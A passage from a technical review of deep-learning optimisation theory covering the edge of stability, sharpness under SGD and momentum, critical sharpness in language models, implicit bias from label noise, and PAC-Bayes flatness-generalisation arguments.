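Here α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's own gradient. The two equations produce a cycle:

1. While x is small, the sharpness rises by about ηα per step.
2. Once s is positive, x changes sign at every step and grows.
3. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall.
4. When s becomes negative, x shrinks and the cycle starts again.

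The third stage works like the entropic force that Di Carlo and colleagues described, except that gradient descent's overshooting, rather than random noise, pushes the weights up the valley walls.

Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent at the edge of stability closely follows the path of a procedure that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their proof assumes that progressive sharpening continues and that only one Hessian eigenvalue is at 2/η.

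Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, removed the second restriction by describing the average path instead of every swing. With one eigenvalue at the limit, the average weights w follow

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where S is the sharpness and σ² is the average of x². The second term acts as a penalty on sharpness. Its strength follows from the requirement that the sharpness stay at 2/η, which gives σ² = 2α/β. In tests on several architectures, including a vision transformer, the solution of this equation stayed close to the actual path of GD over long stretches of training. The loss along the average path falls steadily even when the loss of GD itself jumps up. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training, and it takes progressive sharpening as given. Why the sharpness rises in the first place remains unexplained.

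Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that the sharpness of deep networks finishes just below 2/η, while that of matrix factorisation and two-layer networks often finishes further below it. The two-weight run also finished well below its limit, at 12.8 against 20. It shows how GD can recover from instability, but not why the sharpness of deep networks stays near the limit.

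### Small batches and momentum

With small batches, the sharpness settles below 2/η or does not settle at all, and it is lower for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a different quantity that does reach the limit. SGD takes its steps on the loss of one batch, so they measured the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. Their Batch Sharpness is

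average of (gᵀHg) / average of ‖g‖²,

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the batch loss and the averages run over batches. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, it rose to about 2/η and stayed there for all the batch sizes they tried. The ordinary sharpness was generally lower, by a margin that grew as the batches shrank.

The loss in SGD always fluctuates because of batch noise, so fluctuations alone do not prove that training is at a stability limit. To test for one, Andreyev and Beneventano raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size partway through training. Before Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η, this only made the fluctuations larger, but afterwards it made the loss rise sharply and the weights move to a flatter region. This is good evidence of a real limit, at least in networks of the size they tested.

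Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived the size of the gap by adding noise to the equations of Damian and colleagues. For the sharpness to hold steady, the average of x² must still equal 2α/β. But noise now adds η²σᵤ² to x² at every step, where σᵤ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the top eigenvector. The factor (1 + ηs)² has to be below 1 to offset this, so the sharpness settles below 2/η by about

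ηβσᵤ²/(4α).

The noise variance is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size, so halving the batch should double the gap if α and β stay the same. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agreed with measurements on several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10.

In full-batch training, momentum raises the sharpness limit from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η, where β is the fraction of the previous update added to each new one (a different β from the one above). Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that with small batches momentum instead lowers the level at which Batch Sharpness settles, to 2(1 − β)/η. With η = 0.005 and β = 0.9, the two levels are 760 and 40, compared with 400 without momentum. In their experiments on 8,000 images, batches of 16 or fewer counted as small, and they place much of ordinary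 CIFAR-10 training between the small-batch and full-batch regimes. With momentum, changing the batch size can therefore affect sharpness much more than the change in noise alone would suggest.

### In what sense SGD finds flat minima

Sharpness usually rises during training. Even at the high learning rate of 0.16, the limit for VGG was about twice its initial sharpness. This progressive sharpening conflicts with the simplest reading of the claim that SGD finds flat minima, that training moves the weights from steep regions to flatter ones. At most, the claim can mean that SGD ends in minima that are flatter than others that fit the same data, or that are no sharper than the learning rate allows, given the batch size and momentum.

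The measurements support the second meaning well. They also suggest a different explanation for the sharp minima that Keskar and colleagues found with large batches. In their account, the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of narrow basins. If stability limits the sharpness instead, the sharpness stops rising earlier with small batches, so the weights need not enter such a basin. Both accounts predict flatter minima for smaller batches, so the final sharpness alone is not enough to tell them apart. Neither shows that the flatter minima generalise better, and Cohen and colleagues did not claim this in their 2021 paper.

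### Critical sharpness in language models

Standard methods for finding the top Hessian eigenvalue can take hundreds of iterations, each of which multiplies the Hessian by a vector. The fast attention code used to train language models often does not support this multiplication. Most studies of sharpness have therefore used networks with around 10 million parameters. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026) replaces the eigenvalue with critical sharpness, which needs only the loss. Critical sharpness is 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the optimiser's next update would raise the loss.

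The search first doubles or halves a trial learning rate until one value lowers the loss and the next raises it. It then repeatedly halves the interval between them until the ends differ by less than about 6%. In the two-weight network at (2, 0.6), a trial value of 0.4 lowers the loss and 0.8 raises it. Four halvings narrow the interval to 0.45–0.475, which gives a critical sharpness of about 4.3, compared with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 4.5 at that point. This search evaluates the loss six times. Kalra and colleagues typically needed five or six evaluations in real networks when an earlier search had supplied a good starting value.

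Critical sharpness differs from sharpness because it depends on the direction of the update. For GD on a quadratic loss, it is an average of the Hessian eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the squared gradient norm along each eigenvector. It equals the sharpness only if the gradient points along the top eigenvector, and is otherwise lower. In a full-batch test on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose gradually from early in training, while the critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped to the limit. Critical sharpness can therefore miss early sharpening, although both measures rose gradually with smaller batches.

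Language models usually train with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Adam scales the step for each parameter separately, so the curvature that matters for stability is that of the Hessian after the same rescaling. Kalra and colleagues derived its limit as

(2/η − γ) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where γ is the strength of the weight decay and β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. With the common value β₁ = 0.9, the second factor is 19. Weight decay hardly matters at typical settings: with η = 0.0003 and γ = 0.1, it lowers the first factor from about 6,667 by only 0.1.

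They trained GPT-style models with about 100 million parameters on web text. The rescaled sharpness fell while the learning rate was being raised, stayed at the limit while the rate was then held constant, and rose while the rate was finally lowered. Critical sharpness changed in the same way but stayed somewhat below the limit.

For a larger model, Kalra and colleagues used checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Its critical sharpness dropped quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pretraining, which covered 4 trillion tokens (word pieces), and through a further stage on 50 billion tokens of more selective data. The learning rate was falling for nearly all of this time, which would raise the curvature limit and explain the trend. But they measured the loss on batches about 60 times smaller than those used in training, and had to rebuild Adam's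 internal averages because the originals were unavailable. The results show that the curvature rose, but not how close the model was to its limit.

### Learning-rate decay and fine-tuning

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this also improves the model after fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers. The researchers pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, either lowering the learning rate or holding it constant after the initial rise, and then searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model. The table compares the constant rate with the best of the decaying schedules on each measure.

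| Model and training | Loss before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, pretraining only | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| 8B, pretraining only | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| 1B, with an added stage on selected data | +0.062 | +0.8 |
| 8B, with an added stage on selected data | +0.102 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens and an added stage | +0.055 | +1.4 |

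The constant learning rate gave a worse loss and a better final score every time, though some of the gains were small. Lowering the rate also made the Hessian trace of the 1B model two to three times as large. Among the 1B models, a larger trace went with a lower score after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71), but there were few models and only one had trained at a constant rate. The loss in the table comes from held-out text, so lowering the rate made the models sharper but better at predicting new text. Flatter minima therefore do not always generalise better, even to text of the same kind.

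Flatness seems to help these models keep more of their abilities when fine-tuning moves their weights. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied an earlier finding that longer pretraining can improve a model but leave it worse after fine-tuning. They estimated sharpness by adding random noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. In two public models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, this estimate stayed steady while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the developers lowered it. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned successive SmolLM3 checkpoints with a fixed learning rate, the loss of general abilities also jumped at that point, too suddenly for more pretraining alone to explain.

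Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They did not control the pretraining of the public models, so something else, such as the mix of training data, may have changed at the same time. Their noise test and the Hessian trace also measure average curvature, whereas the stability limit applies to the largest eigenvalue. The experiments in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* strengthen the case for a causal link, because SAM, higher peak learning rates and shorter decay phases all reduced forgetting.

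Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters at different learning rates and compared them at equal fine-tuning loss. Models fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general abilities, and their internal activations changed less. A low learning rate at the end of pretraining, by contrast, appears to make a model easier to damage.

Kalra and colleagues adapted critical sharpness to predict such damage. Their relative critical sharpness is based on the smallest learning rate at which an update computed for one task would raise the loss on another. They applied it to the pretrained OLMo-2 7B, with updates from various mixtures of mathematical text and the original web text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative critical sharpness for web text was about ten times that for the other tasks, so only very small steps would leave the original abilities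 intact. Adding web text reduced it, and at about 70% web text the learning-rate limits for the different tasks were roughly equal. This mixture allowed the largest learning rate that would not harm any of the tasks.

They then trained the model on 1 billion tokens of each mixture at several learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, which pushed the model's pretraining loss past the limit. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, held up best within that limit. The best compromise was about 60% web text at a learning rate of 0.00003, close to the 70% suggested by the sharpness measurements. Staying within the limit protected general abilities but held back learning on the new task.

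## Mathematical theory of how SGD chooses among minima

The learning rate limits how sharp a minimum SGD can settle in, but many minima are usually flat enough to meet that limit. In the two-weight network with a learning rate of 0.1, GD can settle at (4, 0.25) as well as at (1, 1). Theories of how SGD chooses among such minima start from the noise in its gradients.

### Batch noise as a temperature

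Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, wrote each SGD step as a gradient descent step plus a random displacement with covariance η²C/M, where η is the learning rate, M is the batch size and C is the covariance of the gradient for a single example. The gradient descent step moves the weights downhill by an amount proportional to η, so the noise covariance per unit of descent is proportional to η/M. When the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, the learning rate and batch size affect the path only through this ratio.

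Hoffer and colleagues had instead kept the noise per update, η²/M, constant, which gives their square-root rule. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained two VGG11 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same ratio η/M (η = 0.001 with batches of 128, and η = 0.005 with batches of 640) and got similar learning curves. Scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size also reproduced small-batch curves more closely than the square-root rule. Hoffer and colleagues had found the reverse on the same dataset, so which rule works better probably depends on details of the training procedure.

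If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and training runs for an extremely long time, the probability of finding SGD at θ becomes proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), with T = ησ²/(2M). Physicists use the same formula for particles in a heat bath, where T is the temperature. For two minima A and B at low temperature, it gives

p(A)/p(B) = √(det H_B / det H_A) × exp((L_B − L_A)/T),

where det H is the product of the Hessian eigenvalues. The first factor favours the wider minimum and the second favours the deeper one. Suppose A has a quarter of B's curvature in ten directions and the same curvature in all others, while B's loss is lower by 0.01. The first factor is then 1,024. At T = 0.01, SGD is about 377 times as likely to be at A, but at T = 0.001 it is about 22 times as likely to be at B.

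*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) used this trade-off to predict an optimum batch size. Too little noise would leave SGD in deep but narrow minima, and too much would keep it from fitting the data. Smith and Le derived a noise scale of about ηN/M, where N is the number of training examples, so the best batch size should grow in proportion to both η and N. When they trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, which was proportional to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude. This supports the noise scale as the quantity that matters, but they did not measure whether the best networks were also the flattest.

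A more basic problem is that the temperature formula compares isolated basins, whereas the minima of large networks tend to form connected surfaces with many flat directions. On the two-weight curve of minima, for example, one Hessian eigenvalue is zero everywhere, so every determinant is zero and their ratio is undefined.

### Noise that is larger in steep directions

Batch noise also varies with direction. Jastrzębski and colleagues assumed that near the end of training the gradient covariance C roughly equals the Hessian, which would make the noise largest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

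To see why this matters, take one direction with curvature λ and noise variance c. The noise pushes the weights away from the minimum and the gradient pulls them back. In the small-step approximation, their squared displacement averages ηc/(2Mλ), which raises the loss by ηc/(4M). If c is the same in every direction, steep and flat directions therefore add equally to the loss. If c = λ, a direction adds ηλ/(4M), and the total over all directions is

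average rise in loss = (η/4M) × Hessian trace.

At the same learning rate and batch size, a minimum with twice the trace then has twice the average rise in loss. Where minima of different curvature are connected, SGD can lower its average loss by moving to flatter ones.

Di Carlo and colleagues studied a valley with curvature g(y) where the noise had the same strength everywhere, and the push towards wider parts was proportional to g′(y)/g(y). If the noise variance is instead proportional to the curvature, the push is proportional to g′(y), and the weights follow gradient descent on the curvature itself.

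In experiments with four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that a higher η/M went with a lower top Hessian eigenvalue and better validation accuracy. The stability limit also predicts lower sharpness at higher learning rates, so this result does not specifically support the noise account. *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (Luo and Wang, 2020) later showed numerically that the simple relation between loss, trace and η/M may fail outside the special case Jastrzębski and colleagues had assumed. The Hessian and the gradient covariance then have to enter the formula separately.

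### The loss that SGD approximately minimises

A second approach is to find the smooth path that the steps of SGD follow on average. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* to derive the gradient penalty that Geiping and colleagues later added to full-batch training.

The derivation is easiest for full-batch GD. Gradient flow is the limit of GD with infinitely small steps. Over a time η it changes the weights by approximately

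−η∇L + ½η²H∇L,

where the second term appears because the gradient changes along the way. GD uses the starting gradient for the whole step, so it lacks that term. A flow that matches GD must cancel it, which requires adding ½ηH∇L to the gradient. This extra piece is the gradient of (η/4)‖∇L‖². GD with small but finite steps therefore follows gradient flow on the loss plus (η/4)‖∇L‖².

In SGD, the gradient of each batch depends on how far the earlier batches have moved the weights. Smith and colleagues averaged this effect over every order of the batches in one epoch. Because a batch can follow any other batch but never itself, the average has no terms that pair a batch with itself. Their absence produces a penalty of η/4 times the average of ‖∇L_batch(θ)‖² over the batches. The modified loss is the training loss plus this penalty.

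The average squared norm of the batch gradients is the sum of ‖∇L‖², which is zero at any minimum, and the variance of the batch gradients around ∇L. For small batches, this variance is roughly proportional to 1/M, so the strength of the penalty again depends on η/M. In this derivation, the penalty describes a steady bias in the average path rather than escape from basins. When each epoch uses every example exactly once, the noise cancels at first order in the learning rate.

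Rudoler and colleagues tested their method for estimating hidden penalties on full-batch gradient descent (GD). They measured how far GD departed from gradient flow and recovered the penalty's predicted coefficient from the difference. The formula for plain SGD may not apply to other optimisers, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) gives a similar derivation for Adam and the related RMSProp.

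The SGD derivation requires the learning rate η times the number of batches per epoch to be much smaller than 1 divided by the curvature. CIFAR-10 has 391 batches of 128 per epoch, so at η = 0.1 the product is about 39, and even a curvature of 1 is far too large for the condition to hold. Smith and colleagues call this assumption an "extreme approximation". But they found that adding the penalty explicitly could improve test accuracy at small learning rates, so the penalty may be useful beyond the range where the proof holds.

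When a network fits every training example exactly, the gradient of every batch and the penalty are both zero, so the modified loss does not favor one perfect fit over another. SGD continues to favor some minima over others only if the examples keep producing errors.

### Label noise in the two-weight network

Suppose the input is 1 and the target is 1 + ε, where ε is fresh noise with mean zero and variance σ² at every step. On the curve w₁w₂ = 1, the gradient for one example is −ε(w₂, w₁). Its mean squared length is σ²(w₁² + w₂²), so the penalty is

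(η/4)σ²(w₁² + w₂²) = (η/4)σ² × Hessian trace.

The rest of the loss is constant along the curve, so the modified loss is lowest at (1, 1) and at its mirror image (−1, −1). With η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01, the penalty is 0.0005 at (1, 1) and about 0.0023 at (3, ⅓).

In this network the drift also follows directly from the update rule. Let r = w₁w₂ − 1 − ε be the error on the current example. Each step subtracts ηrw₂ from w₁ and ηrw₁ from w₂, and multiplying out gives

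new (w₁² − w₂²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (w₁² − w₂²).

As long as ηr is small, any error, positive or negative, makes the weights more equal in size. Without label noise, the errors vanish when GD reaches the curve, so the drift stops there. The same factor explains why the earlier run from (5, 0.21) ended at a flatter point, since its large swings produced large errors.

With label noise, r² averages at least σ², so the difference between the squares shrinks by at least about 0.01% per step in this example. Halving it takes at most about 7,000 steps. With batches of 128 independent examples, the variance of the averaged noise is 128 times smaller, and halving can take nearly 900,000 steps. Geiping and colleagues' standard SGD run took 117,000 steps. A preference for flat minima can have little effect before training ends.

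Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, studied a case with no label noise and very small steps. Their two-layer networks square the input to each hidden unit, and a similar "teacher" network supplies the targets. Training always ended at the zero-loss solution closest to the random starting point, because a conserved quantity (like w₁² − w₂² under gradient flow in the two-weight network) prevented movement along the surface of solutions. Because these solutions are all rotations of one another, they have the same curvature, and the result can't show whether noise would have favoured flatter ones.

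### Theorems on label noise

Three papers proved that label noise produces a similar drift in more general networks. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied networks that already fit the training data and receive fresh label noise at each step. They showed that SGD moves away from such a solution if a nearby one has a smaller mean squared gradient of the network's output. At a perfect fit with squared error, that quantity is the trace of the Hessian.

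Damian, Ma and Lee proved in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) that SGD with label noise reaches an approximate stationary point of the loss plus a curvature penalty. For small learning rates η, the penalty is proportional to the trace of the Hessian. At larger rates it grows faster than the trace, and it becomes infinite as an eigenvalue of the Hessian approaches 2/η. In the two-weight network with η = 0.1, the drift at (3, ⅓) is about 1.8 times as fast as it would be if the penalty were proportional to the trace.

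Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, described the whole path SGD takes along a surface of minima in the limit of small learning rates. With label noise, the weights move along that surface in the direction that reduces the trace of the Hessian fastest. This movement takes on the order of 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate, so a learning rate ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many steps.

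These theorems are the strongest mathematical support for the claim that SGD seeks flat minima. But *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) points out that they cover only networks with a single output. When a network has several outputs, some can be noisier than others, and the preference for flatness can then disappear.

### Gradient fluctuation and sharpness

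Xu and colleagues studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input x by a series of weight matrices. The target is Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is noise that can't be predicted from the input. Many settings of the weights reproduce V exactly. Multiplying one layer by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in the next layer preserves the product of the matrices, but can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp.

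They started from the modified loss and let η shrink to zero, instead of following SGD step by step. Among all the weights that minimise the ordinary loss, this limit selects those with the smallest mean squared batch gradient, which they call the gradient fluctuation. Their main theorem is that all the selected minima have the same Hessian eigenvalues. The inputs, the matrix V, the label noise and the number of layers determine these eigenvalues, and the initial weights have no influence. The theorem also gives an exact formula for the Hessian trace. The selected minima are the flattest possible only if the label noise is isotropic, meaning that it has equal variance in every output direction and no correlation between outputs.

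The reason is visible with two layers, W₁ and W₂. Let Σₓ be the covariance of the inputs, Σ_ε the covariance of the label noise and d the number of outputs. Tr stands for the trace of a matrix, and ‖W₂‖² is the sum of its squared entries. At a minimum, with batches of one example,

Hessian trace = Tr(Σₓ) ‖W₂‖² + d × Tr(W₁ΣₓW₁ᵀ)

gradient fluctuation = Tr(Σₓ) Tr(W₂ᵀΣ_εW₂) + Tr(Σ_ε) Tr(W₁ΣₓW₁ᵀ).

If every output has independent noise of variance σ², Σ_ε is σ² times the identity matrix. The first term of the fluctuation becomes σ² Tr(Σₓ)‖W₂‖² and the second becomes σ²d × Tr(W₁ΣₓW₁ᵀ). The fluctuation is then σ² times the Hessian trace, so minimising one minimises the other. When the noise differs between outputs, the fluctuation weights the rows of W₂ by their noise, while the trace weights them equally.

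For example, a network might have two independent inputs of variance 1 and two outputs that should copy them, with label noise of variance 1 on the first output and 0.01 on the second. Setting both weight matrices to the identity gives one of the flattest minima. Minimising the fluctuation instead gives second-layer weights of about 0.84 for the first output and 2.67 for the second, with first-layer weights of about 1.19 and 0.38.

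| | Flattest minimum | Minimum with least fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 8 | 18.7 |
| Gradient fluctuation | 4.04 | 3.13 |

An error on the noisy output disturbs the weights connecting every active hidden unit to that output, including the weight from the unit that serves the quiet output. Shrinking that unit's activity reduces the disturbance. The quiet output then needs a large second-layer weight to restore its signal. The larger weight adds little fluctuation because the quiet output's errors are small, but it adds curvature because the Hessian trace does not depend on which output is noisy.

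More generally, the fluctuation lies between the trace times the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ε and the trace times the largest. (The paper prints this inequality with the two quantities exchanged.) The ratio of fluctuation to trace can therefore vary widely when the noise is very unequal. In the deep linear model, the trace at the selected minimum grows at least as fast as the square root of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and at most in proportion to that ratio.

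Xu and colleagues tested the prediction by training pairs of networks, one with isotropic label noise and the other with unequal label noise. Three-layer linear networks reached the minimum possible trace with isotropic noise, but became much sharper when the noise had a standard deviation of 10 on one output and 0.1 on the other. The sharpening stopped when they switched such a run to GD with batches of 1,000. This is evidence that batch noise causes the sharpening, because full-batch descent has no fluctuation penalty at a minimum.

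The other tests used nonlinear models. Small fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs), recurrent networks and transformers learned to imitate larger networks of the same kind. The transformer had one attention layer with two heads, followed by an MLP with four hidden units. The researchers also trained a two-layer network on MNIST with noisier labels for five of the ten classes. With both squared error and cross-entropy, more unequal noise led to a larger Hessian trace. The increase levelled off when the noise was extremely unequal, which the researchers attribute to training ending before the networks reached their sharpest minima.

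These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism isn't limited to linear networks. However, the noise was often far stronger than the signal. In the linear test, its variance on the noisy output was 100 times that of the correct answer. The researchers also made the noise more unequal by reducing it on some outputs, which lowered the total. In the linear theory only the ratios matter, but in nonlinear networks the amount of noise might also matter.

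Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise could help explain why transformers sharpen during training. In ordinary text, words such as "the" are often easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not, so some outputs of a language model would be much noisier than others. They did not test this on a language model, and their proof assumes that the noise is independent of the input, whereas uncertainty about the next word depends heavily on the preceding words. Progressive sharpening also occurs in full-batch training, so unequal noise cannot be its only cause.

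Their theorem also shows why the rise or fall of sharpness during training is a poor test of which minima SGD tends to reach. If training always ends at the same sharpness, the direction of change depends only on whether the run starts above or below that level. A better measure is the gap between the final trace and the smallest trace of any solution to the task.

### Noise and simpler networks

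Other theorems concern how many different neurons a trained network uses. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) studied two-layer ReLU networks with one output and an unlimited number of hidden neurons. Each neuron's input weights and bias form a vector that determines where in the input space the neuron switches on. Liang and colleagues proved that after training these vectors point in a limited number of directions. Neurons that share a direction can merge into one without changing the function, so the network's effective width is finite, which the paper calls effective width collapse.

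The bound is 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups, including the case where all of them fall on one side. Each division gives two activation patterns, because the neuron can be active on either side. Within one pattern, the pull of the training errors is a simple function of the neuron's weights, and weight decay opposes it, so at most one direction per pattern can remain on average. The pattern in which no input activates the neuron contributes none.

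For nine points in general position in a plane, P is 37 and the bound is 73. Liang and colleagues trained a network of 1,000 hidden neurons on nine such points. The neurons whose weights had not shrunk almost to zero formed a few clusters, and directions within each cluster differed by less than 0.05 degrees.

The bound does not depend on the width of the network, but it grows very quickly with the size of the data. The bound is a number with about 5,000 digits for 50,000 inputs in general position with 3,072 values each, which is the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The theorem explains how an infinitely wide network can act like a finite one, but it does not show that realistic networks need few neurons. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound on width is too weak to guarantee generalisation.

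The role of batch noise is also unclear. The proof adds independent random noise to every weight to establish a unique final distribution, then lets this added noise shrink to zero. It also requires weight decay, although any fixed positive strength will do. Earlier work had found a bound of 2P, only one higher, for networks that fit the data with the smallest total weight, without reference to any training algorithm. The preference for small weights may therefore explain much of the collapse.

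Effective width counts directions in the weight space of a single neuron, which has only one more dimension than the input, so it differs from the five kinds of low dimension defined earlier. It still implies degeneracy, because if two neurons share a direction and have nonzero output weights, one can contribute more and the other less without changing the network's output.

In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) proposed a more direct link between batch noise and simplicity. They considered sets of weights that SGD cannot leave once it enters them. For example, two hidden neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients and so stay identical, and a neuron whose weights are all zero can stay at zero. Each such set corresponds to a smaller network inside the larger one.

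Noise can draw the weights towards these sets even when the average gradient points away. Suppose half of all batches multiply the distance from the set by 1.5 and the other half by 0.6. One batch of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.9, so over many steps it almost certainly shrinks towards zero, even though the average factor is 1.05. Chen and colleagues derived conditions for this attraction and found vanishing and duplicate neurons in trained deep networks. They argue that a long early phase at a high learning rate helps generalisation by strengthening the attraction.

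In the two-weight network, this attraction and the label-noise drift are the same process. If w₁ = w₂, both weights receive the same update and remain equal. Otherwise each step multiplies the difference w₁ − w₂ by 1 + ηr. On the curve of minima r averages zero, so these random factors average 1, and multiplying by them repeatedly shrinks the difference in the long run. The point (1, 1) is the flattest solution on its branch of the curve and also the simplest, because one number describes both weights. In networks with unequal label noise, the flattest solution can differ from the one SGD approaches.

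### Larger steps

Most of these theorems describe SGD in the limit of small steps, where descent is stable. But in Andreyev and Beneventano's experiments, SGD reached a stability limit at ordinary learning rates. Xu and colleagues say that their theory cannot explain the edge of stability, and that very large steps might suppress the sharpening the theory predicts. Lowering the learning rate late in training brings SGD closer to the theorems' conditions, but also greatly slows any drift along the minima.

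In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) dropped the small-step assumption for one simple model, the diagonal linear network. This model is in effect a row of two-weight networks, one per input feature, whose outputs are added together. They proved that as the number of features grows, the loss and the Hessian trace follow predictable curves, even at fixed step sizes too large for training to converge. In their simulations, some larger steps made the loss rise sharply while the trace fell, much as in the unstable run of the two-weight network.

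Instead of small steps, their proof assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution, that every step uses a new example, and that the number of features tends to infinity. No comparable theory yet covers a deep nonlinear network trained for many epochs on a fixed dataset at an ordinary learning rate.

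## Comparisons of flatness and generalisation across trained networks

SGD may reach flat minima without those minima generalising better. Researchers have studied the link between flatness and generalisation by proving bounds, comparing large numbers of trained networks, and deliberately making networks flatter or sharper.

### The PAC-Bayes inequality

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that flat minima have short descriptions. PAC-Bayes bounds turn a similar idea into a guarantee about new data. Before seeing the training set, one chooses a probability distribution P over the weights, called the prior. After training, one chooses a second distribution Q, such as the trained weights w with random noise of standard deviation σ added to each. In a standard version, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

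average test error ≤ average training error + √[(KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)],

where both averages run over networks drawn from Q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. If P has the same noise level and is centred on w₀, then KL is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²).

Flatness matters because σ can be larger at a flat minimum before the training error rises, and a larger σ reduces KL. Suppose n is 50,000, δ is 0.05 and the trained weights are at a distance of 10 from w₀. If σ can be 0.1 without raising the training error, the last term is 0.22, so test error exceeds training error by at most 22 percentage points. If σ can be only 0.02, the last term is above 1 and the bound is useless.

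A low bound guarantees good generalisation, but a network with a high bound may also generalise well. The guarantee covers the noisy networks, not the trained network itself. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, note that almost all existing bounds are too loose to be informative about current networks. A proof alone is therefore weak evidence that flatness explains why these networks generalise.

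### The rescaling objection

A ReLU unit's output is proportional to its input when the input is positive. Multiplying a ReLU layer's incoming weights by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. But this divides the Hessian entries for the incoming weights by α² and multiplies those for the outgoing weights by α². *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this to argue that flatness, as usually defined, cannot explain generalisation.

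In the two-weight network, for example, moving from (1, 1) to (1000, 0.001) raises the sharpness from 2 to about a million without changing the function. Rescaling the weights of any ReLU network that generalises well can likewise make it arbitrarily sharp without affecting how well it generalises. In deep networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large.

Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. The connected region of low loss around any minimum has infinite volume, because it extends infinitely along the curve of equivalent weights, so all minima are equally flat by this measure. If sharpness is defined as the highest loss within a fixed distance, rescaling can shrink one layer until a step of that length sets it to zero.

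PAC-Bayes bounds with equal noise on every weight also change under rescaling. With a prior centred on zero, the squared distance from the prior's centre and the Hessian trace are both 2 at (1, 1) and both 100.01 at (10, 0.1). For the same small rise in training loss, the noise variance σ² must be about 50 times smaller at the second point, which makes the KL term about 2,500 times as large. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* argues that combining sharpness with weight size makes a measure more robust, because rescalings that lower one often raise the other.

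The two-weight network is an exception to the pattern that *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes, because both quantities rise together as the weights become unequal. Dinh and colleagues point out that KL divergence does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Stretching the prior and the noise along with the weights leaves the bound the same.

The objection shows that sharp minima can generalise, but it does not show that flat minima can generalise badly. Qiao and Wang (2025) stress this difference in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* and note that rescaling cannot make a sharp solution arbitrarily flat. On the two-weight curve, for example, the sharpness never falls below 2. However, *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) describes networks that fit the training data but generalise badly. These networks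 can be rescaled to match a given level of flatness.

### Measures that allow for rescaling

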